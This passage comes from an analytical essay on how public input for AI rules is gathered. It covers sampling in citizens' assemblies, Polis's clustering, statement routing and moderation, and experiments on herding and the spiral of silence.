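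Landemore concedes that a draft based on a "massive but possibly unrepresentative fraction of humanity" would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. This is a reasonable defence of starting with an imperfect document, but it helps less with self-selection. Everyone could see that women had been excluded, whereas nobody could tell from a chatbot consultation which opinions were missing because the people who held them had ignored it. The later assemblies could correct this only if they also recruited people who don't use the chatbots and were free to discard the draft.

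*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a different use for a citizens' assembly. Landemore and Tang compare the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt, where everyone does best by cooperating but stops cooperating if they expect others to defect. A slowdown would therefore require checks on what each side is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. They argue that evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. Recruitment would matter even more here than for writing a constitution, since a government that disliked the outcome could cite any skew in the membership as a reason to ignore it.

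Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, works from the local level up. It calls for community assemblies and global deliberation to be "at the heart of international AI governance", and for community decisions about AI to draw on everyone they affect. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on AI governance, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. Its focus on affected people resembles the carers' standard in the medicine-dose example, so a random national sample would not necessarily be the right test of its results.

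There is also some disagreement about what assemblies are good for. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that they are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, because these questions benefit from slow thought and do not require members to diagnose an urgent technical fault. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on sortition and deliberation, an objection that applies however well an assembly's members are chosen. It favors studying the lasting publics that shape how people behave together, whereas an assembly disperses after a limited time.

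### If almost everyone declines

Critics of sortition argue that an assembly cannot be representative when nearly everyone declines the invitation. Flanigan and colleagues put the usual acceptance rate at 2% to 5%. Volunteers may still be typical despite the low rate, but if people who distrust AI companies accepted half as often as everyone else, matching the assembly on age, education and region would not reveal that they were underrepresented.

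Organisers can reply that they also make it easier for people to attend. Climate Assembly UK paid members £150 per weekend and covered travel, accommodation and, where needed, childcare and the cost of bringing a carer. This helps people who want to come but cannot afford to. It probably does less for people who find the subject dull or think nobody will listen to them, although a large enough payment might attract some of them too.

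Outreach can also bring in more people from groups that rarely volunteer. Climate Assembly UK sent 20% of its letters to the most deprived areas, where it expected fewer replies. In the final assembly, 36% of members had few or no qualifications, almost exactly the share in the population, even though highly educated people dominated the pool of volunteers. But people who volunteer from a poor district may still differ from their neighbours in the same way that volunteers differ from everyone else.

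Organisers of an assembly on AI could follow the example of the quota on climate concern and set quotas for AI use and trust in AI companies. They would need a benchmark from a survey with little self-selection, ideally one with a random sample, such as the Pew Research Center's American panel. This would be harder for a worldwide assembly, because many countries lack good figures and no register covers all the world's addresses. Even with quotas, a small assembly's votes would be an imprecise measure of public opinion, since a perfect random sample of 110 people has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points on an evenly divided question. The assembly's reasons and proposals are therefore more useful than the exact percentages in its votes.

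Compulsory service, as in jury duty, would deal with self-selection most directly. If everyone invited had to serve, the first random draw would determine the membership. Flanigan and colleagues note that everyone would then have an equal chance of a seat. Their own method cannot give that chance to someone who would always decline, because it selects only from volunteers. In practice, some people would still need to be excused for illness or caring duties, and members who resented being there might contribute little. Compulsion would also require a law. A government could pass one for a national assembly, but an AI company cannot oblige anyone to attend, and no authority could do so for a global assembly.

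## Polis: who writes, who votes and which statements get shown

Polis is a free, open-source web platform where thousands of people can vote, whenever it suits them, on short statements written by other participants. A citizens' assembly, by comparison, gives about a hundred people time to talk. Polis's developers started work in 2012. Organisers have since used it to discuss rules for Uber in Taiwan and to gather input for a national climate assembly in Austria, and Anthropic used it to collect principles from the public.

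An organiser writes a prompt, adds some seed statements and sends people a link. Participants see one statement of up to 140 characters at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also submit their own statements for others to vote on. They cannot reply to anyone, and they can leave at any time.

### From votes to opinion groups

As votes come in, the software groups people who vote alike. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method, which has three main steps:

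1. Record the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, counting agree as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If 80% of voters agreed and 20% disagreed, everyone who did not vote on it gets 0.6.
2. Reduce the table to a two-dimensional map with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which people's votes vary most. People who vote alike end up close together.
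3. Divide the people on the map into clusters, which are the opinion groups. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that separates them most clearly.

The map leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes, unless they voted on every statement available at the time, according to the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis.

The Taiwanese consultation on Uber attracted nearly 2,000 people, about 100 of whom wrote almost 200 statements. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 98 statements and 1,238 people remained. The people fell into two groups, one supporting Uber and one opposing it, but both wanted drivers to have liability insurance. Wording affected the votes, as opponents of Uber tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

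The map for that consultation captured about 28% of the variation in people's votes, so most of the differences between participants did not appear on it. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, also objects that filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them, and that principal component analysis is not meant for yes-or-no answers. Grossi's third objection is that the clustering step minimises total distance across all participants, so it can put a few people in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

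### The case for Polis

The strongest argument for Polis is that participants can add options the organisers did not think of. If Meta's forum on AI glasses had used Polis, any participant could have proposed the missing rule on bystanders' consent, and the others could have voted on it if the organisers let it through. Someone could likewise have added "treat both groups equally" as an option in the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

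The lack of replies also has advantages. The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* argues that it stops people from provoking one another, and Small and colleagues add that nobody can drag a thread off topic. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) supports the concern about replies with a field experiment on Facebook, in which researchers varied whether posts had supportive comments, opposing comments, both or none. The comments changed how later users engaged with the posts, so a few vocal people could influence a much larger audience.

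Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* describes an experiment with 520 Americans in six private Reddit groups. People who found the discussion toxic or polarised were more likely to stay silent, but active users who had the same impression commented more. Paying people $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment got more of them to participate, but only moderately reduced the dominance of the heaviest users. Polis makes it easier for reluctant people to take part because they can express an opinion without writing anything or facing a hostile reply.

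In a presentation, Wright lists free use and the preservation of minority positions among Polis's strengths, but warns that moderating the statements, analysing the votes and writing the report take a lot of work.

Polis does not deal with self-selection. The organisers decide who hears about a conversation, and usually anyone with the link can join. The Polis FAQ cites a German conversation with over 33,000 participants as evidence of the tool's scale. With random sampling, that number would be enough for a population of any size, as the FAQ says, but these participants were early supporters of Aufstehen, a left-wing movement. Polis can be used with a carefully recruited sample, but the organisers have to arrange the recruitment themselves.

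### Who writes and who votes

The best evidence on how people use Polis comes from *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026). Gelauff searched the web for published Polis data and analysed 119 conversations, each with at least 100 participants, containing about 6.5 million votes in total.

In this observational study, nobody randomly assigned organisers or participants to different settings, so a difference between two kinds of conversation may come from their topics or participants. The conversations aren't a random sample either, because Gelauff could find only those with public data. One Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119 conversations, and Aufstehen's conversation supplied about three in ten participants.

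The table shows what people did in their first session, which for most was their only session. A participant at the 25th percentile was more active than a quarter of the other participants.

| | 10th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes | 1 | 6 | 28 | 63 | 136 |
| Time between first and last vote | 0 seconds | 49 seconds | 4 minutes | 11 minutes | 24 minutes |

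At least one participant in ten cast a single vote and left. 15.8% of participants wrote a statement, and at most one in ten wrote two or more. The Computational Democracy Project gives a lower figure of about one writer for every ten voters.

Only a minority of participants write statements, but this is weaker evidence of a vocal minority than it would be in a discussion forum. Someone who writes ten statements still has only one vote on each. Many people who wrote nothing may have found that someone had already expressed their view. They also had a say by voting, unlike silent readers on Reddit.

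Writers have a different kind of power because they supply the statements everyone else votes on. If one side wrote most of the statements, as in the medicine-dose example, the votes on each statement could still be accurate, but most of the candidate rules would come from that side. The 15.8% figure doesn't show whether this happens. To find out, researchers would need to compare the opinions of people who write statements with those of people who only vote.

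Some participants also vote far more than others. The busiest tenth cast at least 136 votes each in their first session, while the average across all sessions was about 58. They must therefore have cast at least 23% of all votes.

Heavy voters can supply a disproportionate share of the votes on a statement even though nobody votes on it twice. Suppose 10 of 100 participants vote on every statement and the other 90 vote on 28 each. With 200 statements, a typical one gets 10 votes from the heavy voters and about 13 from everyone else, so a tenth of the participants supply 44% of its votes. With only 30 statements, the heavy voters still supply 10 votes but the others supply 84, and the heavy voters' share falls to 11%.

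Gelauff found 48 conversations in which participants could get through most of the available statements, and the median participant voted on 93% of the statements. In another 64, the list was too long to finish, and the median participant voted on 15%. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar average of 18% across 18 Polis datasets.

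People given a list of statements short enough to finish cast a median of 33 votes in their first session, while people given a longer list cast 27 in the same amount of time. Gelauff suggests that people continue because they can see that they might finish. This is plausible, but Gelauff grouped the conversations by how much of the list people completed, so the gap in completion between 93% and 15% is partly a result of the grouping. The difference in votes is better evidence, though shorter or simpler statements could also explain it.

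Across all the conversations, those with 10% more statements had only about 2% more votes per participant. If that relationship is causal, doubling the number of statements would cut the votes on each by over 40%, so an organiser who accepts every idea would have less evidence on each one.

Casual participants also have little influence on the opinion groups. At least a quarter cast six votes or fewer in their first session, too few to be included in the map unless they vote on every statement or come back. Only 8.5% came back after an hour or more. The true figure may be higher, because Polis mostly recognises people by a browser cookie and may count someone who returns on another device as a new participant.

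People who disagree with the majority may also lose a little influence, because they took about 10% longer to vote on a statement than people in the majority. If everyone stops after the same few minutes, people who often hold minority views will vote on slightly fewer statements.

### How the software chooses the next statement

When a list of statements is too long to finish, the result depends on which ones people see. Polis draws each participant's next statement at random but gives some statements better odds than others. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, the software gives priority to statements that are new, help place people on the map or are likely to build consensus, and less priority to statements that many people pass on.

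Gelauff worked out the exact rule from the source code:

priority = [(1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × *a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of votes on the statement so far. The estimated rate of agreement, *a*, is the number of agree votes plus 1, divided by *S* + 2. The estimated rate of passing, *p*, is calculated the same way from pass votes. Because of these additions, both rates start at one half and a statement's priority never reaches zero. The last term is a bonus for new statements. It falls from 9 with no votes to 3 after ten votes and gradually approaches 1.

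*E* is the statement's extremity, which measures how much you can learn from a vote on it about a person's place on the map. In *Divisiveness/consensus metric in automatic report*, one of the developers explained that this differs from how evenly a vote is split. A statement can split participants evenly and still have low extremity if the split has little to do with the main opinion groups.

A statement's chance of being next is its priority divided by the total priority of all the statements the participant could still see. Suppose two statements have ten votes each and the same extremity. Everyone agreed with one of them and everyone disagreed with the other. Nobody passed on either, so the two differ only in *a*:

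- Everyone agreed: *a* = (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) = 11/12
- Everyone disagreed: *a* = (0 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) = 1/12

The first rate is 11 times the second. The formula squares everything, so the popular statement has 11² = 121 times the priority. If these were the only two statements left, the software would show the popular one first 121 times out of 122. With thirty votes each, the rates are 31/32 and 1/32, and the popular statement has 31² = 961 times the priority.

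Assuming equal extremity is reasonable here because a statement on which everyone votes the same way cannot separate the groups. The next table sets extremity to zero throughout. For comparison, a statement with no votes has a priority of 5.06.

| Votes so far | All agree | All disagree | All pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 16.1 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| 30 | 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

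The first few voters strongly influence what later participants see. A statement's priority triples if the first three people agree with it, but falls by a factor of 80 if all three pass, and it may then rarely get a chance to recover. Passing can mean that a statement is unclear or irrelevant, but the Computational Democracy Project says there is active discussion of whether people also pass on expert opinions because of their technical language. In a conversation about AI, a useful proposal about training data, for example, could stop being shown because early voters passed on its technical wording.

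Votes are rarely unanimous, and the advantage of agreement is much smaller when they aren't. If eight of ten voters agree with one statement and eight of ten disagree with another, the rates are 9/12 and 3/12, and the popular statement has nine times the priority. This difference is still large enough for wording to affect exposure. Suppose 80% of people think a chatbot should not answer every question about medicine doses. At equal extremity, "The chatbot should answer every dose question" would get far less exposure than "The chatbot should not answer every dose question", although a vote on either reveals the same opinion.

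Small and colleagues defend the agreement term as a way to promote consensus, and it saves participants from voting on one unpopular idea after another. But near-unanimous rejection of a rule is also a form of consensus, and a company writing rules for a chatbot would want to know about it. The Computational Democracy Project's FAQ describes the priority as based on divisiveness and doesn't mention that it also favors statements people agree with. Small and colleagues call the routing method "somewhat ad hoc and heuristic".

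When people vote on nearly every available statement, routing changes little except the order in which statements appear. It matters most in the long, open-ended conversations that attract the most ideas.

### The bug that made routing uniform

Until January 2018, Polis gave every available statement the same chance of being shown next. A bug in the source code made it do so again from March 2025 to July 2026. Organisers who relied on the published description during that period would have wrongly expected a weighted draw.

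Gelauff points out that the bug created a natural experiment. It could help explain why so many statements on Polis are popular. Among statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 81.7% had more agreement than disagreement. One possible reason is that routing mostly shows people agreeable statements, which encourages them to write more of the same. If so, the statements participants wrote while the bug was active should have been less agreeable, and unpopular statements should have received about as many votes as popular ones.

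Gelauff has not yet run this comparison. It would first require identifying which conversations the bug affected, and many organisations run their own copies of Polis. The conversations before and during the bug also had different topics and participants, so a difference between them might not come from routing.

Some evidence suggests that unequal exposure is not the main explanation for the high share of popular statements. If unpopular statements were left out of the count because they received too few votes, lowering the vote threshold should reduce that share. But the share was 83.6% at a threshold of fifty votes and only slightly lower, 80.2%, at a threshold of one. Routing could still affect what people choose to write.

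### What organisers add and remove

Participants can set much of the agenda on Polis, but organisers write the first statements, called seeds. Organisers wrote a median of 23 seeds before a conversation opened, and one wrote 142. They can also choose to show the seeds first. Polis' official guidance, *Seed Comments*, recommends including seeds on both sides of the issue.

By the end of the median conversation, the organisers' opening seed statements made up only 17.6% of all statements. Polis therefore gives participants a much larger role than an ordinary survey, in which the organisers write every question. But the earliest participants see little besides the seeds, and they rarely come back.

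Of the organisers' seed statements with enough votes to count, 70% won majority support, compared with 84% of participants' approved statements. Organisers may be more willing to include unpopular opinions because they want to test both sides. Participants may also write what they expect others to like after seeing many popular statements. Gelauff's data cannot separate these explanations.

Organisers also decide which new statements other people can see. Under strict moderation, a statement stays hidden until an organiser approves it. Under permissive moderation, it appears at once, but an organiser can remove it later. About half of the conversations with a known policy used strict moderation. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* recommends rejecting spam, duplicates and statements that combine several ideas. It also says that participants do not find out whether their statements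 were accepted.

| Statements by participants | Lists people could finish | Longer lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted | 5,418 | 31,948 |
| Rejected, all statements pooled | 48.3% | 44.8% |
| Rejected, median conversation | 14.0% | 30.1% |
| Seen by another participant, pooled | 40.4% | 45.8% |
| Seen by another participant, median conversation | 89.8% | 87.9% |

Organisers rejected about 45% of all submitted statements, but the typical conversation had a much lower rejection rate. The pooled figure counts every statement equally, so a few large, heavily moderated conversations can dominate it. If nine organisers each received 20 statements and rejected three, while a tenth received 1,000 and rejected 500, the pooled rejection rate would be about 45% but the median would be 15%. The pooled figure is the chance that a statement drawn at random from the whole collection was rejected, while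 the median is a better guide to what a typical organiser does.

Organisers may reject a statement for reasons other than suppressing an opinion. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had at least ten votes with other statements in the same conversations. Agreement was 9.3 points lower for the rejected statements, mostly because more people passed on them. Disagreement was only 2.6 points higher, which could be due to chance. This suggests that organisers mostly removed statements that people found unclear or irrelevant, as the guidance recommends. But these 1,212 are only about 7% of the rejected statements. Most of the others had few or no votes from other participants, so the same test cannot show what kind of opinions they contained.

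Slow approval can have much the same effect as rejection. In Aufstehen's conversation, 26% of responses came in the first 24 hours. If an organiser takes a day to approve a new statement, most people who have already voted will never see it. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is sensitive to the order in which people arrive and that early statements collect more votes than late ones.

Organisers added further statements during 61% of the conversations. Some of these were probably edited versions of participants' ideas, since about 9.8% closely resembled a statement a participant had already written and only 0.2% resembled one written later. Organisers can't edit a statement, and the official guidance is to reject one that combines two ideas and resubmit its parts as separate seed statements. This can make the votes easier to interpret, but it also lets organisers choose the final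 wording.

### Votes that authors never cast

When a participant submits a statement, Polis automatically records them as agreeing with it. This is usually a safe assumption, but people might submit an opinion just to test how others react to it.

To check, Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict whether they agreed with their own statements. An author who had supported certain earlier statements would probably agree with the new one if other supporters of those statements tended to agree with it. The data allowed a prediction for 6,980 statements, about half of those examined. The method predicted that the author disagreed with 18.5% of these 6,980 statements.

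The true share could be quite different, because nobody asked the authors whether they agreed with their own statements. Gelauff also used the method to predict each author's view of the next statement they voted on that someone else had written, and the predictions were only slightly more favourable for authors' own statements. Perhaps authors write things they don't believe, or the method is too imprecise to detect their support. A single automatic vote makes little difference to a statement with a hundred votes, but it can matter for one with three. Polis could avoid the problem by asking authors to vote on what they write.

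### How many opinion groups are there?

Polis can only sort participants into two to five opinion groups, so it would split them even if everyone held much the same views. Reports on Polis conversations often begin with the number of groups, as if it were a finding about the public.

Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, using the same range. The result matched the published number in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9.

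| Number of groups | Reported by Polis | Recalculated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 10.7% |

The two calculations differ because Polis updates its groups while people are still voting. Each update starts from the previous map and groups, and the software changes the number of groups only after the new number has come out best in several updates in a row. This keeps the display stable during a conversation, but it also makes the final groups depend on the order in which votes arrived. The published data contain only the last state, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the earlier updates.

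The mismatch shows that a headline such as "the public falls into two camps" can depend on the software's history as well as on people's opinions. Gelauff does not claim the recalculated numbers are more accurate, and choosing the right number of clusters is difficult with any method. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis once voting has closed.

The number of groups can also affect which statements seem to have broad support. Huang and colleagues selected principles for Anthropic's experimental model by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the groups' estimated probabilities of agreeing. A statement with an 80% chance of agreement in every group scores 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five.

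## Experiments with visible votes

Organisers of a vote on Polis or a similar tool must decide how much of the running result to show participants. A participant who sees that 80% of others support a rule may support it too, either because so many people seem unlikely to be wrong or because disagreeing feels uncomfortable. To measure this effect, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who saw no votes or different ones. Three well-known experiments had such groups, though none concerned AI.

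### A music market with parallel worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where visitors could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants were mostly young Americans recruited through a website for teenagers. The software randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. It split the rest among eight "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs, similar people and no downloads.

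The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. One run showed the songs in random order and the other put the most downloaded songs at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report the effect sizes in the eight worlds. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if one song has them all.

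| | Random order | Most downloaded first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of playing the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality of downloads | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

Inequality was lower in the independent groups, at 0.19 in the run where the other participants saw songs in order of popularity. Which songs became hits also varied between worlds. Salganik and colleagues found that songs that did best in the independent group rarely failed and the worst rarely became hits, but almost any other result was possible.

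Much of this effect may have come from attention. In the run that listed songs by popularity, people who saw download counts downloaded 40% of the songs they played, compared with 38% in the independent group. The counts strongly affected which songs people played, but perhaps had much less effect on whether they liked them. A survey in which everyone votes on every rule would remove the effect on attention. Polis only partly removes it, because earlier votes influence which statements its software shows next.

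Salganik and Watts repeated the popularity-order version with 2,930 older and more international participants. Downloads were about as unequal as before, but the worlds differed less from one another, possibly because these participants played twice as many songs. The winners also changed. An acoustic ballad that had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Across all songs, the correlation between average ranks in the two groups was 0.52, compared with 0.93 when the researchers had changed the display but recruited similar people. In these experiments, recruitment affected which songs won more than the display did, but the display had more effect on how far ahead they finished.

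*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of people and also found herding. Letting each agent choose up to 12 songs made the worlds diverge less, which fits the explanation that playing more songs weakens the effect.

A download is a weak substitute for a vote on a moral rule because downloads were free, participants could not vote against a song, and half of them downloaded nothing. However, Salganik and colleagues expected influence to be stronger outside the experiment, where people talk to one another and see advertising.

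### One vote on a news site

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested the effect of a single vote. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments on a news-sharing site to receive an up-vote, a down-vote or no added vote.

When researchers gave a comment an artificial up-vote, the next reader was 32% more likely to up-vote it than a comment they had left alone, according to MIT News. This is a relative increase, so if 10 readers in 100 would normally up-vote a comment, about 13 would do so after the artificial vote. The final scores of these comments were 25% higher on average. An artificial down-vote had no clear effect on the final score, because it attracted both further down-votes and up-votes from readers who apparently wanted to correct it. Herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT,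 general news or "fun".

As with Austin's budget survey, the researchers had to ask whether opinions had changed or different people had voted. Unlike the Austin researchers, they could follow the same users over time. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that an up-vote attracted only people who tended to vote positively, and concludes that changed opinions explain at least a significant part of the effect.

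The experiment did not test agreement with a policy, since people may up-vote a comment for being funny or well written. It also took place on one site, which the researchers could not name. Duncan Watts, one of the music researchers, asked whether the positive bias was specific to that site.

A similar experiment on Reddit gave partly contrary results. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) randomly voted on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

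| Artificial vote | Final score of posts | Final score of comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | +11.0% | no clear increase |
| Down | −5.2% | −37.4% |

Reddit users do not seem to have up-voted the down-voted comments to compensate. The most likely reason is that Reddit ranks comments by score, so fewer people see a comment after a down-vote, whereas the site in the 2013 experiment ordered comments by time. The averages also depend heavily on a few very popular items. The two experiments give decent evidence that early approval can attract more approval, but the effect of early disapproval seems to depend on the site.

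### Guessing facts in groups of twelve

Songs and comments have no correct score, so neither experiment could show whether influence made the crowd's judgement worse. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) used questions with known answers, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, asked each student six questions five times each, and paid them for good estimates. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.

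When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Students nevertheless became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with an identity:

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

All three terms use squared distances. Suppose the true answer is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120. Their average is 90, so the group error is 10² = 100. The individual errors are 1,600 and 400, which average 1,000, and the diversity is 900. After seeing each other's guesses, they move to 85 and 95. Both are now closer to the truth, and the average individual error falls to 125, but diversity falls to 25 and the group error is still 100. The true answer was between their guesses and is now above both. In the experiment, the group's estimates also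 shifted so that the truth was nearer the edge of their range.

The statistic displayed also mattered. The students' first guesses for Switzerland's population density had a median of 130 people per square kilometre, but a few enormous guesses pulled the mean up to 2,644. The true figure was 184. Showing the mean instead of the median would have given the students a very different signal.

Later studies conflict on whether social influence helps or harms accuracy, and *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues that this depends on how people's first guesses are spread. Lorenz and colleagues did not test opinions, though they presumed that herding would be stronger where no correct answer exists. A rule for a chatbot has no correct answer to measure error against, but organisers could still mistake convergence for independent agreement.

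### Political and moral questions

In 2019, Macy and colleagues used parallel worlds to study political opinions. Americans stated their party and then judged 20 statements on social issues. *The marginal majority effect* describes how participants in eight of the worlds learned whether Republicans or Democrats in their world had so far supported each statement more, but not by how much. *Analysis and control of agreement and disagreement opinion cascades* (2021) reports that early movers set off cascades, and that participants' original political leanings did not predict which side each party would end up on.

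Entrenched opinions are probably harder to move. *Polarizing Political Polls* (2023) studied how charts of poll results can increase polarisation. Its second experiment switched from gun policy to obscure policies, partly because Americans' views on guns were so fixed. Most people have thought much less about chatbot rules than about guns, so their answers about those rules may be easier to influence.

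Evidence on how much people conform on moral questions is mixed. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* reports preliminary findings that people conform less when their values are at stake. But in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, participants often changed a private judgement to match a group of humans or avatars. The average conformity rate was 32% for violations of care and 52% for violations of fairness.

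Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant recent test, reported in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They recruited 2,159 people through Prolific and gave each two real disputes from a Reddit forum where users judge whether someone behaved badly. Participants gave a verdict and said how sure they were. Some then saw how Reddit users had split, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then answered again. Judgements weakened in 15.9% of cases after people saw the split, compared with 5.3% in the control group. Among those who saw it, the rate was 27.3% for people in the minority and 7.9% for people in the majority.

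"Weakened" includes people who kept their verdict but felt less sure of it, so fewer than 15.9% would have cast a different vote. Showing the split also made some people more confident. However, participants had committed to an answer before seeing anyone else's, so the effect could well be larger when the percentages come first. They were given no arguments or new facts, so Chen and colleagues do not claim that the revised judgements were better.

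### How the first few votes can pick a winner

A small influence can have a large effect on a close result because it acts on every later voter. Suppose people choose one at a time between two chatbot rules that the public likes equally. When the rules are tied, the next voter has a 50% chance of choosing each. When one leads by any margin, the next voter has a 60% chance of choosing it.

If the votes were hidden, each rule would usually get between 47% and 53% of 1,000 votes. With visible votes, one rule pulls ahead and keeps attracting 60% of voters, so it usually finishes with between 57% and 63%. The first few voters mostly determine which rule wins.

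From a lead of one vote, the chance that the other rule ever catches up is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds. From a lead of *k* votes, it has to close the gap one vote at a time, so the chance is (2/3)^*k*. Once the rules are tied again, each is equally likely to win. The leader's chance of winning a long vote is therefore

1 − ½ × (2/3)^*k*

| Current lead | Leader's chance of winning |
| --- | --- |
| 1 vote | 67% |
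| 2 votes | 78% |
| 3 votes | 85% |
| 5 votes | 93% |
| 10 votes | 99% |

The first voter, who sees no earlier votes, gives the rule they choose a two-in-three chance of winning. If the company ran the vote eight times with different people, rules A and B would each win about four times. Each time, the company could report that roughly 60% of the public preferred the winner.

The less popular rule can win too. Suppose 55% of people would choose A if they saw no votes, and visible votes again add ten points to whichever rule leads. If B gets ahead, A's share among later voters falls to 45%, so B can keep its lead. B wins about 24% of the time. If more than 60% of people prefer A, most voters choose it even when it is behind, so it eventually takes the lead. Visible votes are therefore much more likely to change the winner when preferences are closely split.

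### People who think they are outnumbered say less

Visible opinions can also distort a result without changing anyone's mind. According to the spiral of silence theory, people who believe they are in the minority speak less because they fear disapproval. Their opinion then looks even rarer, which discourages others who share it from speaking.

In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) surveyed members of twelve political communities on Reddit and received 439 responses. A language model proposed controversial topics, and active members confirmed that these were acceptable to discuss. People who thought they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time and were half as likely to post as people who thought they were in the majority. They were also less willing to up-vote a post that shared their view, so replacing posts with one-click votes may not fully solve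 the problem of minority silence.

These figures imply that about 28% of people who think they are in the minority would speak, and about 56% of those who think they are in the majority. If 1,000 people split 600 to 400 and everyone knows which side is larger, about 335 people would speak for the majority and 112 for the minority. A reader would see a 75 to 25 split instead of 60 to 40.

Zhao and colleagues found a gap of about this size in Reddit's main community for American politics. Of its active members, 58.6% described themselves as liberal, but 74.4% of the shared content had a liberal slant. If liberals posted twice as often as everyone else, they would produce 73.9% of the posts. The match is suggestive, but the gap could have other causes. The community accepts links only from approved news outlets, and liberals may enjoy posting more.

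The survey relied on what people said they would do and cannot establish cause. Members were more willing to share minority opinions in communities they considered diverse. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, they were less willing where moderation was stricter. An organiser who removes statements to keep a consultation civil might therefore discourage people who feel outnumbered.

### What AI input tools show participants

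Processes for collecting public views on AI reveal very different amounts.

| Process | What participants learn about others' opinions |
| --- | --- |
| Many projects in OpenAI's 2023 grant programme | The share of participants supporting a statement |
| Polis | A map of the opinion groups, if the organiser turns it on |
| Moral Machine | The average of earlier players, after 13 dilemmas |
| Meta's forums | Other people's arguments, though the final survey is private |
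| PRISM | Nothing |

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the teams presented statements with the share of participants who supported them. It does not specify whether people saw that figure before they voted, which would make a big difference. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some of that change could have come from different people taking part or from people seeing the results, as well as from people reconsidering.

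Polis does not show a running vote total on the statement a participant is judging, so it avoids the most direct form of influence. Participants can still see from the map whether their group is large or small, which is close to the information that weakened judgements in Chen and colleagues' experiment. PRISM's participants rated chatbots alone, and OpenAI's later collective alignment survey did not show participants the criteria that others wrote. Participants in both therefore answered independently but could not learn from one another.

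There is a good case for showing votes. People who want to write a rule that both sides can accept need to know what each side thinks. Three of the OpenAI teams designed their processes to find such rules, and one, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. Published votes can also counter the spiral of silence, since people who wrongly believe they are outnumbered may speak up when a private ballot shows otherwise. But Salganik and Watts note that although popularity figures are useful to each individual, the more people rely on them, the less the combined result reflects their independent preferences.

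### Voting first and seeing results afterwards

The simplest compromise is to ask people to vote, show them the results, let them vote again, and keep both answers. The first vote measures people's current opinions before they see the results. The second shows how they respond to others' opinions, and organisers can use it to look for agreement. Organisers should not treat the second vote as the considered opinion that deliberation aims for unless participants have also heard reasons.

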